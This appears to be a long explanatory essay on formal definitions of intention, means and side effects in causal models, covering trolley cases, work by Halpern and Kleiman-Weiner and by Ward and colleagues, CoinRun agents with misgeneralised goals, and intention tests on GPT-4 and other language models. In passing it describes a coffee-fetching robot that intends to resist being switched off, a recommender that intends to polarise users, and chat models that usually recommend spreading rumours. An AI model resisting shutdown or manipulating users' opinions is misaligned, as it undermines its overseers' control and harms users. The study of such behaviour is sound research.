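The gardener and the potter now have different diagrams. Both have arrows from watering to wet soil and mud, and from wet soil to growth. For the gardener, the utility node is growth, which makes wet soil a possible means and mud a side effect. For the potter, the utility node is mud, and wet soil and growth are both side effects. The utility node also distinguishes what the gardener values for its own sake from things that can only be instruments, such as wet soil.

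But the analyst has to know which of them is the potter before drawing the diagram. With the theorem, one can derive possible means from a given end, but the arrows don't determine which node should be the end. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. A causal graph can represent the physical stance, in which one predicts the system from how it works. An influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, in which one treats the system as an agent with goals, and the analyst adopts this stance by sorting the nodes.

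This step is still necessary when an algorithm draws the diagram. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes an algorithm that adds a utility node to a causal graph for each variable that contributes value of its own, and none for variables that matter only through their effects. For the gardener, growth would get a utility node and wet soil wouldn't. But the algorithm requires information about which variables contribute value of their own, and this is where the gardener and the potter differ.

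The analyst also supplies the arrows, which are supposed to show how the world really works. Wet soil cannot make dead seed grow, so the diagram for the bed sown with dead seed has no instrumental control incentive on wet soil, unless the analyst draws the gardener's beliefs instead.

The designers of a machine learning system usually know what reward they trained it on, so that reward is a natural choice for the utility node. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make this choice, and deliberately set aside the possibility that training produces a system that optimises something else. Suppose a recommender trained on clicks has instead come to optimise the time users spend on the site. A diagram with clicks as the utility node would then mark the wrong goal, even if all its causal arrows were correct.

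## Can a graph separate intended effects from side effects?

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on an effect if its decision influences its utility through that effect, even if the influence is unwelcome. Intention is narrower, covering only effects that give the agent a reason to act. The gardener intends the tomatoes to grow but doesn't intend the mud, because only the growth is a reason for watering. Several researchers test for intention by imagining that an effect is no longer up to the agent and working out whether the agent would still have reason to act in the same way.

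### Killing one to save five

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about when harming someone is permissible. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Hank can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the loop. Throwing the switch kills one person and saves five in both versions, but people judge it less permissible in the loop.

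An influence diagram shows how the versions differ. In simplified form:

```
side track:  switch ──→ five hit ──→ five die ──→ utility
                └─────→ one hit ───→ one dies ──→ utility

loop:        switch ──→ one hit ──→ five hit ──→ five die ──→ utility
                           └──────→ one dies ──→ utility
```

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first find the best policy, assuming that Hank values every life equally and slightly prefers not to throw a switch. They then delete nodes and solve the diagram again. Hank's intention is a minimal set of foreseen outcomes whose deletion changes the best policy. In the side-track case, Hank would throw the switch even if the diagram contained nothing about the one person, so that person's death is a side effect. He would have no reason to throw it without the nodes for the five, so he intends to save them. In the loop case, deleting the man's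 death makes no difference, but deleting the collision does, because then nothing would stop the trolley. Hank therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

The same method covers plans with several steps. Suppose there is one person on the main track, five on the side track, and nobody on a further branch that has its own switch. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own because it sends the trolley towards the five, but Hank plans to throw the second switch too. He would leave the first switch alone if the one person weren't there, and the second alone if the five weren't there. Because his plan depends on all six people, he intends to save them all.

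All this takes Hank's utilities as given, but an onlooker has to guess them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model the onlooker as starting with probabilities for what Hank might want and which moral norms he might follow. Their program generates many possible Hanks, discards those who would not have done what Hank did, and counts the intentions of the rest. If Hank diverts a trolley from one stranger onto two, a larger share of the remaining Hanks wanted someone to die. If the person he saves is his brother, the wish to save him offers a more innocent explanation.

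To test this, they recruited 100 people online and gave them 11 versions of the side-track story, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, and whether Hank threw it in order to kill the people on the side track or in order to save those on the main track, as two separate questions. In every version, they were more willing to say that he acted to save than that he acted to kill. They mostly suspected him of wanting to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sacrificed his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97 with five adjustable parameters, and at 0.95 with three.

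This is a close fit, but the experiment varied who was on the tracks and kept their shape the same in all 11 versions, so it mainly tested how people infer desires from choices. The contrast that depends on the graph's structure is between the side track and the loop. For that contrast, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues only checked that their model agreed with the direction of earlier findings. In three later experiments on helping and hindering, Sarah Wu found that a model combining inferred intentions with causal judgments best predicted judgments of responsibility.

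### Holding an outcome fixed

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) replace the influence diagram with structural causal models, together with the agent's probabilities and utilities. Instead of using deletion, they hold an outcome at the value the chosen action would give it and ask whether a different action would then be at least as good.

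In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, who doesn't care about Sibella. Louis intends only Rufus's death, because he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but would still plant it if Sibella were.

Suppose that each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under a test that fixes one outcome at a time, he would therefore intend neither death. To avoid this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the test to fix several outcomes together. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set that, once fixed, makes another action at least as good, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. Fixing both deaths removes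 Louis's reason to plant the bomb, but fixing only one does not, so he intends both.

The definition compares the chosen action with a list of alternatives, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. In their example, a philanthropist gains 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic supported and loses 1 for running any programme. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a total of 8, and another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a total of 6. The philanthropist chooses the first, presumably for the sake of both the schools and the clinics. But if the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than the first. Guaranteeing the schools is enough to change the choice, so the definition counts only the schools as intended. If doing nothing is the only alternative in the set, both the schools and the clinics must be guaranteed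 before it becomes as good, so the philanthropist intends both.

A larger reference set can also reveal an intention. Suppose a bystander saves one drowning stranger when he could have saved two others by ruining his new shoes. He acts to save a life if the alternative is doing nothing, but also to keep his shoes dry if the alternative is saving the two. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's case mentions only the rescue and the shoes; the drowning is added here.) They suggest including the action that society regards as moral, along with the default, and accept that people may disagree about the right set. Ordinary talk about reasons also seems to depend on the comparison, since "Why did you save him?" can mean "rather than nobody?" or "rather than those two?"

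A variable that an agent intends to affect can turn out well or badly, so the definition of intending a particular outcome also requires that outcome to be the best of those the agent thinks possible. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that an intended action be one of at least two available actions, and no worse in the agent's view than the others. This helps with accidental success. In another story, Louis sets out to murder his uncle, becomes so agitated on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he thought the pedestrian was a stranger and would have preferred to miss him, so he did not intend to run him over. Donald Davidson's example is harder.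 A climber could save himself by letting go of a rope that holds his companion, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that by then he had no alternative. This gives the right result, but only because the modeler has already decided that the slip was not a choice.

### Guaranteeing the outcome under another action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) gives the most developed version of the test. It starts from a simple formulation, in which an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob and losing the garage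 costs him 60. Setting the fire is then worth 40 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0.

- If the payment were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100. That is more than 40, so Bob would have no reason for the fire. He intends to get the payment.
- If the wreck of Alice's car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0. Bob would light the fire just the same, so the wreck is a side effect.

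The result holds even if Bob cares about the car. Suppose he likes Alice, and the loss of her car lowers his utility by 10. The fire is now worth 30 to him. If the car were already wrecked, leaving the garage alone would be worth −10, so he would still choose the fire. But he has an instrumental control incentive on the car, because a fire that spared it would be worth 40 instead of 30.

The law may still hold an agent responsible for a side effect that was almost certain. Ashton (2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. Neither the 2015 definition nor the 2018 one counts the deaths of the people on board as directly intended, and Ashton extends both with a definition of "oblique intent" for such effects. Ward and colleagues use only direct intent. This is the right choice for representing means and ends because the man, though guilty of killing the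 people on board, doesn't destroy the plane in order to kill them.

The test also counts means as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist being switched off. Suppose the robot gains 10 units of utility from the coffee and loses 1 for each step, so the plan yields 7. If the beans were guaranteed, the robot could skip getting them, still fetch the coffee and end up with 8. The same goes for the other two steps. If the coffee itself were guaranteed, the robot could do nothing and get 10. So it intends the coffee and all three steps, including resisting shutdown, which it was not asked to do.

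### Several reasons and random circumstances

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 and the gift costs 7, so giving is worth 12 − 7 = 5. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so Alice would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she would stop. Any two of the benefits therefore form a minimal set of outcomes whose guarantee would change her decision. Since each benefit belongs to such a set, Alice intends all three. Being on the mailing list never belongs to a minimal set, because removing it from a set makes no difference to what Alice would do.

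Ward and colleagues share this step with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, but also ask in which circumstances the agent intends an outcome. For example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends a submarine to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when they are in the west. Sometimes the signal doesn't get through, and the submarine goes in a random direction. If it enters the minefield anyway, the spy gets the desired result but has not intentionally caused it.

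To express this, they use an intervention that fixes a variable only in certain settings, where a setting is one complete assignment of values to the random background factors. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative from the reference set, U the total utility, and O the variables of interest. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that

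E_π[ U ] ≤ E_π̂[ U_{Y_π|W} ]

The setting e must be in the set of settings for each variable in O, and W stands for all these sets together. The left-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right-hand side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if, in the chosen settings, each variable in Y took the value that the agent's own policy would have given it.

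The last clause requires that nothing in Y or in the sets of settings is superfluous. Without it, Bob would count as intending to wreck the car, because if the payment and the wreck were both guaranteed, the right-hand side would be 100 and the inequality would hold. But guaranteeing the payment alone is enough, so the clause removes the wreck from Y. In the spy's case, the clause removes the settings in which the submarine would have hit the mines whatever the spy did.

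Ward and colleagues use the settings to correct two faults in the 2018 definition. Their example is a recommender that aims to keep people watching. Its best outcome is that a user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot influence whether that happens. Because the recommender intends to affect whether people watch, the 2018 definition implies that it intends to bring about the best outcome it thinks possible, which is that the user falls asleep. The definition also implies that the recommender does not intend people to watch while awake, even though that is why it chooses the videos it does. Under the 2024 definition, the recommender intends people to watch while awake and does not intend them to fall asleep.

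Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed part of the difficulty. They remark that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot but hardly intends to. They add that when an action's results are uncertain, it may make sense to count all the reasonably good outcomes as intended, not only the best one.

### What follows from the definition

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. In the simplest case, this means the outcome would not have happened without the decision. The proof uses the minimality clause. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, and the clause would exclude that setting.

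Because the definition refers to the agent's own model, growth can be the intended outcome for the gardener who waters dead seed. The gardener believes that the seed will sprout, even though no real causal path leads from watering to growth. The definition can therefore distinguish a failed attempt from a lack of purpose, provided that the diagram represents the agent's beliefs. It also handles the case of Louis and his uncle, because in Louis's model the uncle and the pedestrian are two different people, and killing the pedestrian does not serve his goal.

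Intention provably has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive: a directed path from the decision through the outcome to utility. As with that incentive, the arrows alone can rule out an intention, but establishing one also requires the model's equations, which are used to calculate what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed.

In version A of the recommender from the previous section, extreme opinions bring in clicks. If the susceptible users were going to become extreme anyway, the system would switch to ordinary posts, which would get 22 clicks against 17 for polarising ones. The system therefore intends the extreme opinions. In version B opinions don't affect clicks, and in version C extreme opinions reduce them. In both, the system would still show polarising posts if the extreme opinions were guaranteed, so those opinions are a side effect. This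 test separates A from C, which the instrumental control incentive did not.

### The choice of variables

The last version of the recommender is a less clear case. Its equation is Clicks = 10 + 5 × Posts + 20 × Opinion, and polarising posts get 27 clicks. With extreme opinions guaranteed, ordinary posts would get 22 clicks, so the system would still choose polarising posts. The extreme opinions therefore count as a side effect.

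But suppose an analyst adds a node for how appealing users find the posts:

```
posts ──→ appeal ────→ clicks
  │                      ↑
  └────→ opinions ───────┘
```

Appeal equals Posts, and Clicks = 10 + 5 × Appeal + 20 × Opinion. Every policy gets as many clicks as before, but appeal and opinions can now be fixed together, which gives ordinary posts 27 clicks and makes them just as good. Fixing opinions alone gives 22, and fixing appeal alone gives 15, so both are needed and together they form a minimal set. The system therefore intends the extreme opinions, which were a side effect before the extra node was added to an existing arrow.

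Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report a similar problem, which Sander Beckers pointed out to them. Studying gets a student good grades, which lead to a job. Studying subtracts 1 from the student's utility, and the grades and the job each add 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, so the student could skip studying and get 20 instead of 19. If only the job were guaranteed, skipping would give 10, so the student would still study. Only the grades pass the test, so a student who badly wants the job counts as not intending it. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same minimality clause, so it gives the same answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose adding a node for the sense of accomplishment that comes with good grades. The grades are then a means to two ends, and the student intends both of them as well as the grades.

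Even in the loop version of the trolley problem, what Hank intends depends on how finely the model divides events. He intends only the collision if hitting the man and the man's death are separate nodes, but he intends the death if one node covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that a single node is appropriate for an agent who cannot even imagine one without the other. On that view, the causal structure of the tracks does not determine the right set of variables, because the choice depends on how the agent thinks.

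### Reading intentions from behaviour

All of these calculations need the agent's beliefs and utilities, but Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs neither. It uses a policy oracle, a complete record of the policy that a system would adopt under each possible intervention on its environment. One fixes an outcome and checks whether the policy changes, rather than comparing expected utilities. This version keeps the minimality clause and needs no utility node in the diagram.

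With this version, an experimenter can tell the gardener from the potter by seeing which of them stops watering once growth is guaranteed, without asking what they want.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs under two demanding assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it adopts the best policy under every possible intervention, and it must change its policy only for a strict gain in utility. The theorem doesn't apply to the gardener who waters dead seed, because a robustly optimal gardener would not do so. Lapses of attention, habits and mistaken beliefs can all keep an agent's response to a change from reflecting what it intends.

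The behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat turns off the heating when sunshine warms the room, so under this definition it counts as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that almost any adaptive system may qualify, and say that describing a system as having intentions is more appropriate the better it fits the model of a rational agent.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, instead measures how much evidence of intention an agent's policy contains, given a model of the agent's decision problem. The model leaves out the agent's states of mind, but building it already involves assumptions about what the agent knows.

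### Testing game-playing agents and chatbots

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the far right of the level. When earlier researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. They concluded that the agent had learned the wrong goal. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was.

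Ward and colleagues treat a coin placed directly in front of the agent as one it is guaranteed to get. The first agent still heads for the end of the level, so it never intended to get the coin, even on levels where it reliably did so. An observer of the original levels would have misread that success as intended. The second agent gives up on reaching the end once the coin is nearby, so it did intend to get the coin. However, a nearby coin is only roughly guaranteed, since the agent still has to pick it up. Ward and colleagues also couldn't check every minimal set of outcomes, so strictly they showed only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy. It could still have been one reason among several.

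An agent like this may not have beliefs in any ordinary sense. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Trial-and-error training can make an agent more likely to take actions that led to reward, which looks something like acting on a belief. But an agent without a model of its world cannot predict what an action would lead to, so calling this belief may stretch the word too far, as the paper acknowledges. The behavioural test can still classify an effect as intended or unintended, but it doesn't establish whether the agent has the beliefs that Duff's definition requires.

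Ward and colleagues intervened by changing the prompt given to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about the aspirin instead. By the behavioural definition, this change shows that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

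In another dialogue, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple". When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it hinted first at monkeys and then at the fruit. It treated "monkey" as a means, much as the coffee robot treats the beans.

The test gave a questionable result in one dialogue. GPT-4 carried out a routine-looking request involving dangerous material, but refused when Ward and colleagues repeated the request with a sentence saying that the user already had the dangerous knowledge. Because its behaviour changed when the outcome was guaranteed, the test ascribed to GPT-4 an intention to give the user that knowledge. But the added sentence also made clear what the material was. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not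 have recognised it the first time, just as Louis failed to recognise his uncle. They also consider that GPT-4 may have recognised the material both times and that the new wording led it to put more weight on avoiding harm, in which case the ascription might be correct.

The difficulty also arises with requests that aren't dangerous. In a causal model, one can fix an outcome without changing the agent's other beliefs, but a sentence in a prompt also gives the language model information about what kind of conversation it is in. Even the news of the ambulance might change GPT-4's answer because it makes the emergency more credible, or because only the question about aspirin is left.

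### Later tests

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) turned the test into multiple-choice benchmarks and ran it on GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models. In a typical item, a user complains of a headache, and a helpful answer is to suggest a painkiller. A second version adds that the user has already taken one. A model counts as intending to help if it chooses a helpful answer the first time and switches to a different helpful answer the second time. GPT-4, the larger Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models all scored nearly perfectly, while the smallest models in each family did worst.

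A second benchmark was designed to detect unethical means. In one item, the user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their boss. The options include spreading rumours about the boss and talking openly about one's ambitions. The item is then repeated with other jobs available. A model intends the unethical step if it recommends spreading rumours when they are needed and something harmless when they aren't. None of the models did this consistently.

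That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a low score may reflect poor reasoning, or a general readiness to behave badly, as easily as good intentions. Some Llama chat models usually chose the unethical option in both cases. Because they didn't adapt, they scored as not intending it. This applies the definition correctly, since a model that recommends a step whether or not it serves the goal isn't recommending it for the sake of the goal. Ward, Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4 wrote the questions, which makes its own results partly circular, and that multiple-choice answers may not carry over to realistic situations.

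*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) includes a control that the earlier GPT-4 dialogues lacked. In its tests, a language agent chooses one of six action codes. The experimenters change information that should decide the action, such as a reason, a memory or a veto, and compare the choice with a correct answer that they fixed beforehand and hid from the model. As a control, they also change irrelevant details, which should not affect the choice. These tests examine what an action depends on, not which outcomes it is meant to produce, but the same control would help in testing for intentions. If a chatbot changed its answer after any new sentence about the topic, then a change after the sentence guaranteeing the outcome would be poor evidence that it had intended that outcome.

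*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition outside experiments, so that accidentally misleading someone doesn't count as deception. It applies the definition to system design, where an outcome is intentional if the designers structured an algorithm as they did because of that outcome. This test concerns the designers' goals rather than the algorithm's, and the two can differ, as the first CoinRun agent shows.

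### Where the dependence is drawn

Halpern returned to the subject with Meir Friedenberg in *Intents in Actions* (2025), a paper for a conference on AI and law. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, cite that paper for taking the agent's state of knowledge into account. Their own method assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph, and they say that complicated or disputed cases would require dropping this assumption.

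Compagno and Zennaro turn Compagno's smoking example into an experiment by intervening separately on the pleasure and the lung damage to see which intervention changes the smoking. They show in simulated data that this distinguishes the two possible aims. The procedure is close to the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, but it requires the smoker only to respond to pleasure by some fixed rule, not to be rational.

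Compagno and Zennaro also extend Compagno's objection about causal loops to models with utility nodes. The objection doesn't seem to apply to the diagrams of Ward and colleagues, because no arrow in them would run from growth back to watering. The watering does depend on whether growth is guaranteed, but that dependence appears only when someone solves the diagram again or consults the policy oracle. Compagno and Zennaro draw this dependence as an arrow between two copies of the causal model, in what they call a structural final model.

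## Can a goal be drawn as a dependence of an action on its own effects?

The gardener would stop watering if growth were certain anyway, so the watering depends in some way on growth. An arrow from growth back to watering would record this, but it would also create a loop:

watering → wet soil → growth → watering

Once the arrows have equations, a loop can leave the model with no solution or more than one. Suppose the weather is dry and the roots are healthy, so that Growth = Watering. If the gardener waters only when the plants aren't growing, then Watering = 1 − Growth. Substituting gives Watering = 1 − Watering, which is false whether watering is 0 or 1. If the rule is instead Watering = Growth, both values are possible and the model no longer determines what happens. Some loops have exactly one solution, but most work on structural causal models excludes all loops so that the equations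 can be solved in order from causes to effects.

The plants' actual growth comes too late to influence the watering. To avoid the loop, a graph has to make the watering depend on something else. One candidate is the causal relation itself, the fact that watering makes these plants grow. Another is the growth that would occur if the gardener did nothing, which Compagno and Zennaro place in a second copy of the graph.

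### Acting because the action would work

In a 2018 post called *(A → B) → A*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the formula in the title the type of agency. A is an action and B is a goal. If the arrows stand for causation, the formula means that A happens because A leads to B.

One can also read the arrows as functions. A → B is then a function that gives the outcome of each available action, and (A → B) → A is a function that takes the whole of A → B as its input and returns an action. Suppose the gardener dislikes carrying the can and waters only when watering makes the difference between growth and no growth:

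| Plants | Growth if watered? | Growth if not watered? | Gardener's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty tomatoes | yes | no | water |
| Deep-rooted tomatoes | yes | yes | don't water |
| Dead seed | no | no | don't water |
| Waterlogged tomatoes | no | yes | don't water |

Each row is a different function from actions to outcomes, and the last column gives the gardener's response to it. There is no loop because the gardener's choice depends on what watering would do, not on the growth that follows.

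Economists' standard model of choice has the same form. Argmax takes a function that assigns a number to each action and returns the action with the highest number. With growth worth 10 and carrying the can worth −3, as before, watering thirsty tomatoes is worth 7 and leaving them is worth 0, so argmax returns watering. For deep-rooted tomatoes, watering is worth 7 and leaving them is worth 10, so it returns leaving them. Garrabrant sees a looser resemblance in gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which turns information about what small changes would do into an actual small change.

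A function of this type has to lose information. The table has four rows but only two choices, so the choice doesn't always identify the row. In general, m actions and n outcomes allow n^m functions from actions to outcomes, and n^m is greater than m whenever there are at least two outcomes. Garrabrant derives the result from Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which also covers infinite sets, though a commenter on the post noted that comparing sizes is enough.

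This loss helps separate ends from side effects. If the outcomes include mud as well as growth, there are four possible outcomes and sixteen functions from A to B. The gardener responds the same way to any two functions that differ only in mud, and the potter to any two that differ only in growth. Both water thirsty tomatoes, but they have different functions of type (A → B) → A.

Commenters also distinguished the outcome an agent aims at from the one it gets. Let f be the agent's prediction of what each action leads to, t what each action actually leads to, and k the way the agent chooses an action based on its prediction. The agent does k(f), aims at f(k(f)) and gets t(k(f)). For example, a gardener who plants dead seed, thinking it is alive, aims at growth but gets none.

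However, the type (A → B) → A is very permissive. It includes functions that always return the same action, so it also fits someone who waters every day regardless of the results. The formula also treats the route from action to outcome as a single step, so it leaves out intermediate steps such as wet soil unless someone splits A → B into parts.

### Goals in game theory

The computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had already studied these functions under the name "selection functions". *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) used them to describe goals that don't fit the usual model of maximizing utility.

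Their framework has separate functions for moves and outcomes. Let X be the set of moves, R the set of outcomes, and p a function from X to R that describes the agent's situation. A selection function ε gives the moves that the agent finds acceptable in that situation, and a "quantifier" φ gives the acceptable outcomes. The selection function *attains* the quantifier if, in every situation p,

x ∈ ε(p) implies p(x) ∈ φ(p)

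In words, every acceptable move leads to an acceptable outcome. Argmax attains max in this sense. Another pair describes a judge in a beauty contest who wants to have voted for the winner, whoever that is. No ranking of the contestants can express this goal, because whether a given winner is a good outcome depends on how the judge voted.

Hedges and colleagues also prove that acceptable outcomes don't determine acceptable moves. Suppose a gardener wants plants to grow and is willing to use a watering can but not a hose, though either would work. Selecting every move that leads to growth would include the hose, so a description of the end alone omits the gardener's refusal to use it.

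The loop can reappear when there are two agents. AXRP's episode 9 (2021), an interview with Garrabrant, uses chess to introduce the problem. A player's move depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, and that reply depends on the move. In Garrabrant's notation, each player's action determines what the other player's actions would lead to, so each action depends on the other.

Garrabrant says that such a cycle makes sense only if the functions lose enough information to avoid a contradiction. Some loss is inevitable, but it may not be enough. Suppose a thief wants to visit the tomato bed when the gardener is away, and the gardener wants to be there only when the thief comes. No pair of definite choices suits them both. If the thief comes, the gardener should be there, so the thief should stay away. But then the gardener should be elsewhere, so the thief should come.

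Game theorists handle this problem in two ways. When the players move in turn, the first can use backward induction, working out the reply to every possible move before choosing one. The first player's choice then depends on how the second would reply, not on the reply itself. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) expresses this method as a way of combining selection functions. When the players move at the same time, they can choose at random. *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extends John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can do this. With equal stakes, the gardener and the thief would each toss a fair coin. An equilibrium only requires the two choices to be consistent with each other, so it needs no causal loop.

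### Putting a model before the action

In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant writes that "agency is time travel", because through an agent the future can affect the past. The proposed mechanism is less strange than the slogan. An abstract model of the consequences comes first, then the action, and then the consequences themselves:

model of growth → watering → growth

Garrabrant doubts that ordinary causal graphs can represent this properly. The model is a coarse version of the real growth, without the detail of every leaf. Anyone who knew the details could work out the coarse version, which suggests an arrow from the real growth to the model, in the wrong direction. Even if that arrow were left out, one could add a second coarse version at the end of the chain, calculated from the real growth, and nothing in the graph would explain why one copy belongs at the beginning and the other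 at the end.

This seems less of a problem for a gardener, whose expectations come from earlier harvests and can be wrong. Those expectations are separate from the plants, so they can have their own node. The problem is harder when the prediction can't differ from the outcome. Garrabrant's example is a pair of programs that can read each other's code and cooperate because each can prove that the other will.

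*Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (johnswentworth, 2020) draws a cloud around part of a causal graph and an arrow from the cloud to the action inside it. The arrow means that the action depends on the model in the cloud, so changing any of the model's equations can change the action. For example, a gardener who waters plants to make them grow would stop if a neighbour guaranteed their growth, whereas a watering node with no arrows into it would not change.

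Wentworth thinks that no combination of ordinary arrows makes a cloud, but that a detailed graph of ordinary arrows might behave like a graph with clouds when described more coarsely. One partial example is a detector that compares many measurements of the same quantity and lights up if one is far from the rest. The measurements normally agree, but if someone sets one by hand, the detector lights up, as though it took the graph as input and an arrow were missing. The detector isn't an agent, because an agent's action is part of the model it depends on, and the detector is outside the model it responds to.

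### Causal facts as causes

Robert Koons had already defended a similar idea in philosophy in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998). He starts from a definition by Charles Taylor and Larry Wright, on which B occurs for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. Under the second condition, a causal connection is itself a cause, which Koons calls higher-order causation.

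The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that a truth about what B does now can't explain why B is here now. She would refer instead to what earlier instances of B did. Koons replies that a tendency isn't tied to the present occasion. That wings enable flight was just as true in the past, when it helped winged birds to survive and reproduce, and their survival led to the wings of today's birds. Koons writes this as

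(s′ : ((φ & v) |∼ ψ)) ⇝ (s : φ)

Here φ is having wings, ψ is flying, and v is the rest of the bird together with its surroundings. The symbol |∼ means "causes", and ⇝ means "is causally relevant to". In words, the bird in situation s has wings partly because wings cause flight in such birds in situation s′.

It is hard to say what would make a causal fact relevant in this way. Christopher Hitchcock proposed comparing how probable wings are when they promote flight with how probable they are when they don't. Koons objects that the actual world already settles whether wings promote flight, so the other case has no well-defined probability. Hitchcock answers by considering a range of real and imaginary populations, but Koons sees no principled way to choose or weight them.

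Koons instead uses "situations", which are parts of the world that settle some facts and leave others open. Some smaller parts of the situation that caused the winged ancestors to survive leave out the fact that wings cause flight. If none of these would have been enough to cause the survival, that fact was an indispensable part of the cause. A structural causal model allows a simpler test, which is to change the equation for flight and see whether the birds still survive.

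The definition also covers things that have no purpose. Ice can hold open a crack in a rock, and the ice is there because the crack stays open. Fast water keeps a channel clear of silt, and the water flows fast because the channel is clear. Koons excludes these cases by requiring a largely harmonious system of functions, in which performing one function makes many of the others more likely to succeed and seriously hinders few of them. This harmony must also help to explain why things of that kind exist. A bird meets these conditions, but the ice doesn't. With this addition, purpose also depends on how the connection between a trait and its effect fits in with many other connections, and the formula for wings and flight leaves that out.

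### A second copy of the graph

Compagno and Zennaro want to represent purposes without adding intentions to the causal graph. They explain why with a house in which the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room:

weather → temperature ← heater

Suppose someone turns on the heater whenever the weather is bad. A modeller could put this person into the background factors by making the heater run as often as the weather is bad. If that is half the time, the heater in the model runs with the right frequency but independently of the weather, so the room is cold on the quarter of days when the weather is bad and the heater is off.

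Drawing the intention as an ordinary node creates the loop temperature → intention → heater → temperature, so Compagno's objection to loops applies. Compagno and Zennaro also object that such a node makes the person one more mechanism in the house, so the model no longer separates what the house does by itself from what someone does to it.

Time steps remove the loop, because an earlier temperature can affect the heater, which affects a later temperature. If the heater responds to earlier temperatures but not to earlier electricity bills, the graph also distinguishes the warmer room from the bill. Compagno argued in *Final models* (2023) that such a graph contains no real "in order to", because both are equally effects of the heating, but Compagno and Zennaro now accept that models with time steps can separate intended effects from others. They still object that such models need measurements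 from several times and build one agent's rule into the causal system instead of letting different agents act on the same system.

Their own proposal is an operation called an intentional intervention, written do⋆(X⋆ = f(y)), where X is the action and Y is one of its effects. It has two steps:

1. Copy the causal model, and let both copies share the same background factors. The original represents what would happen without the agent. The copy, whose variables have stars, represents what does happen and what researchers observe.
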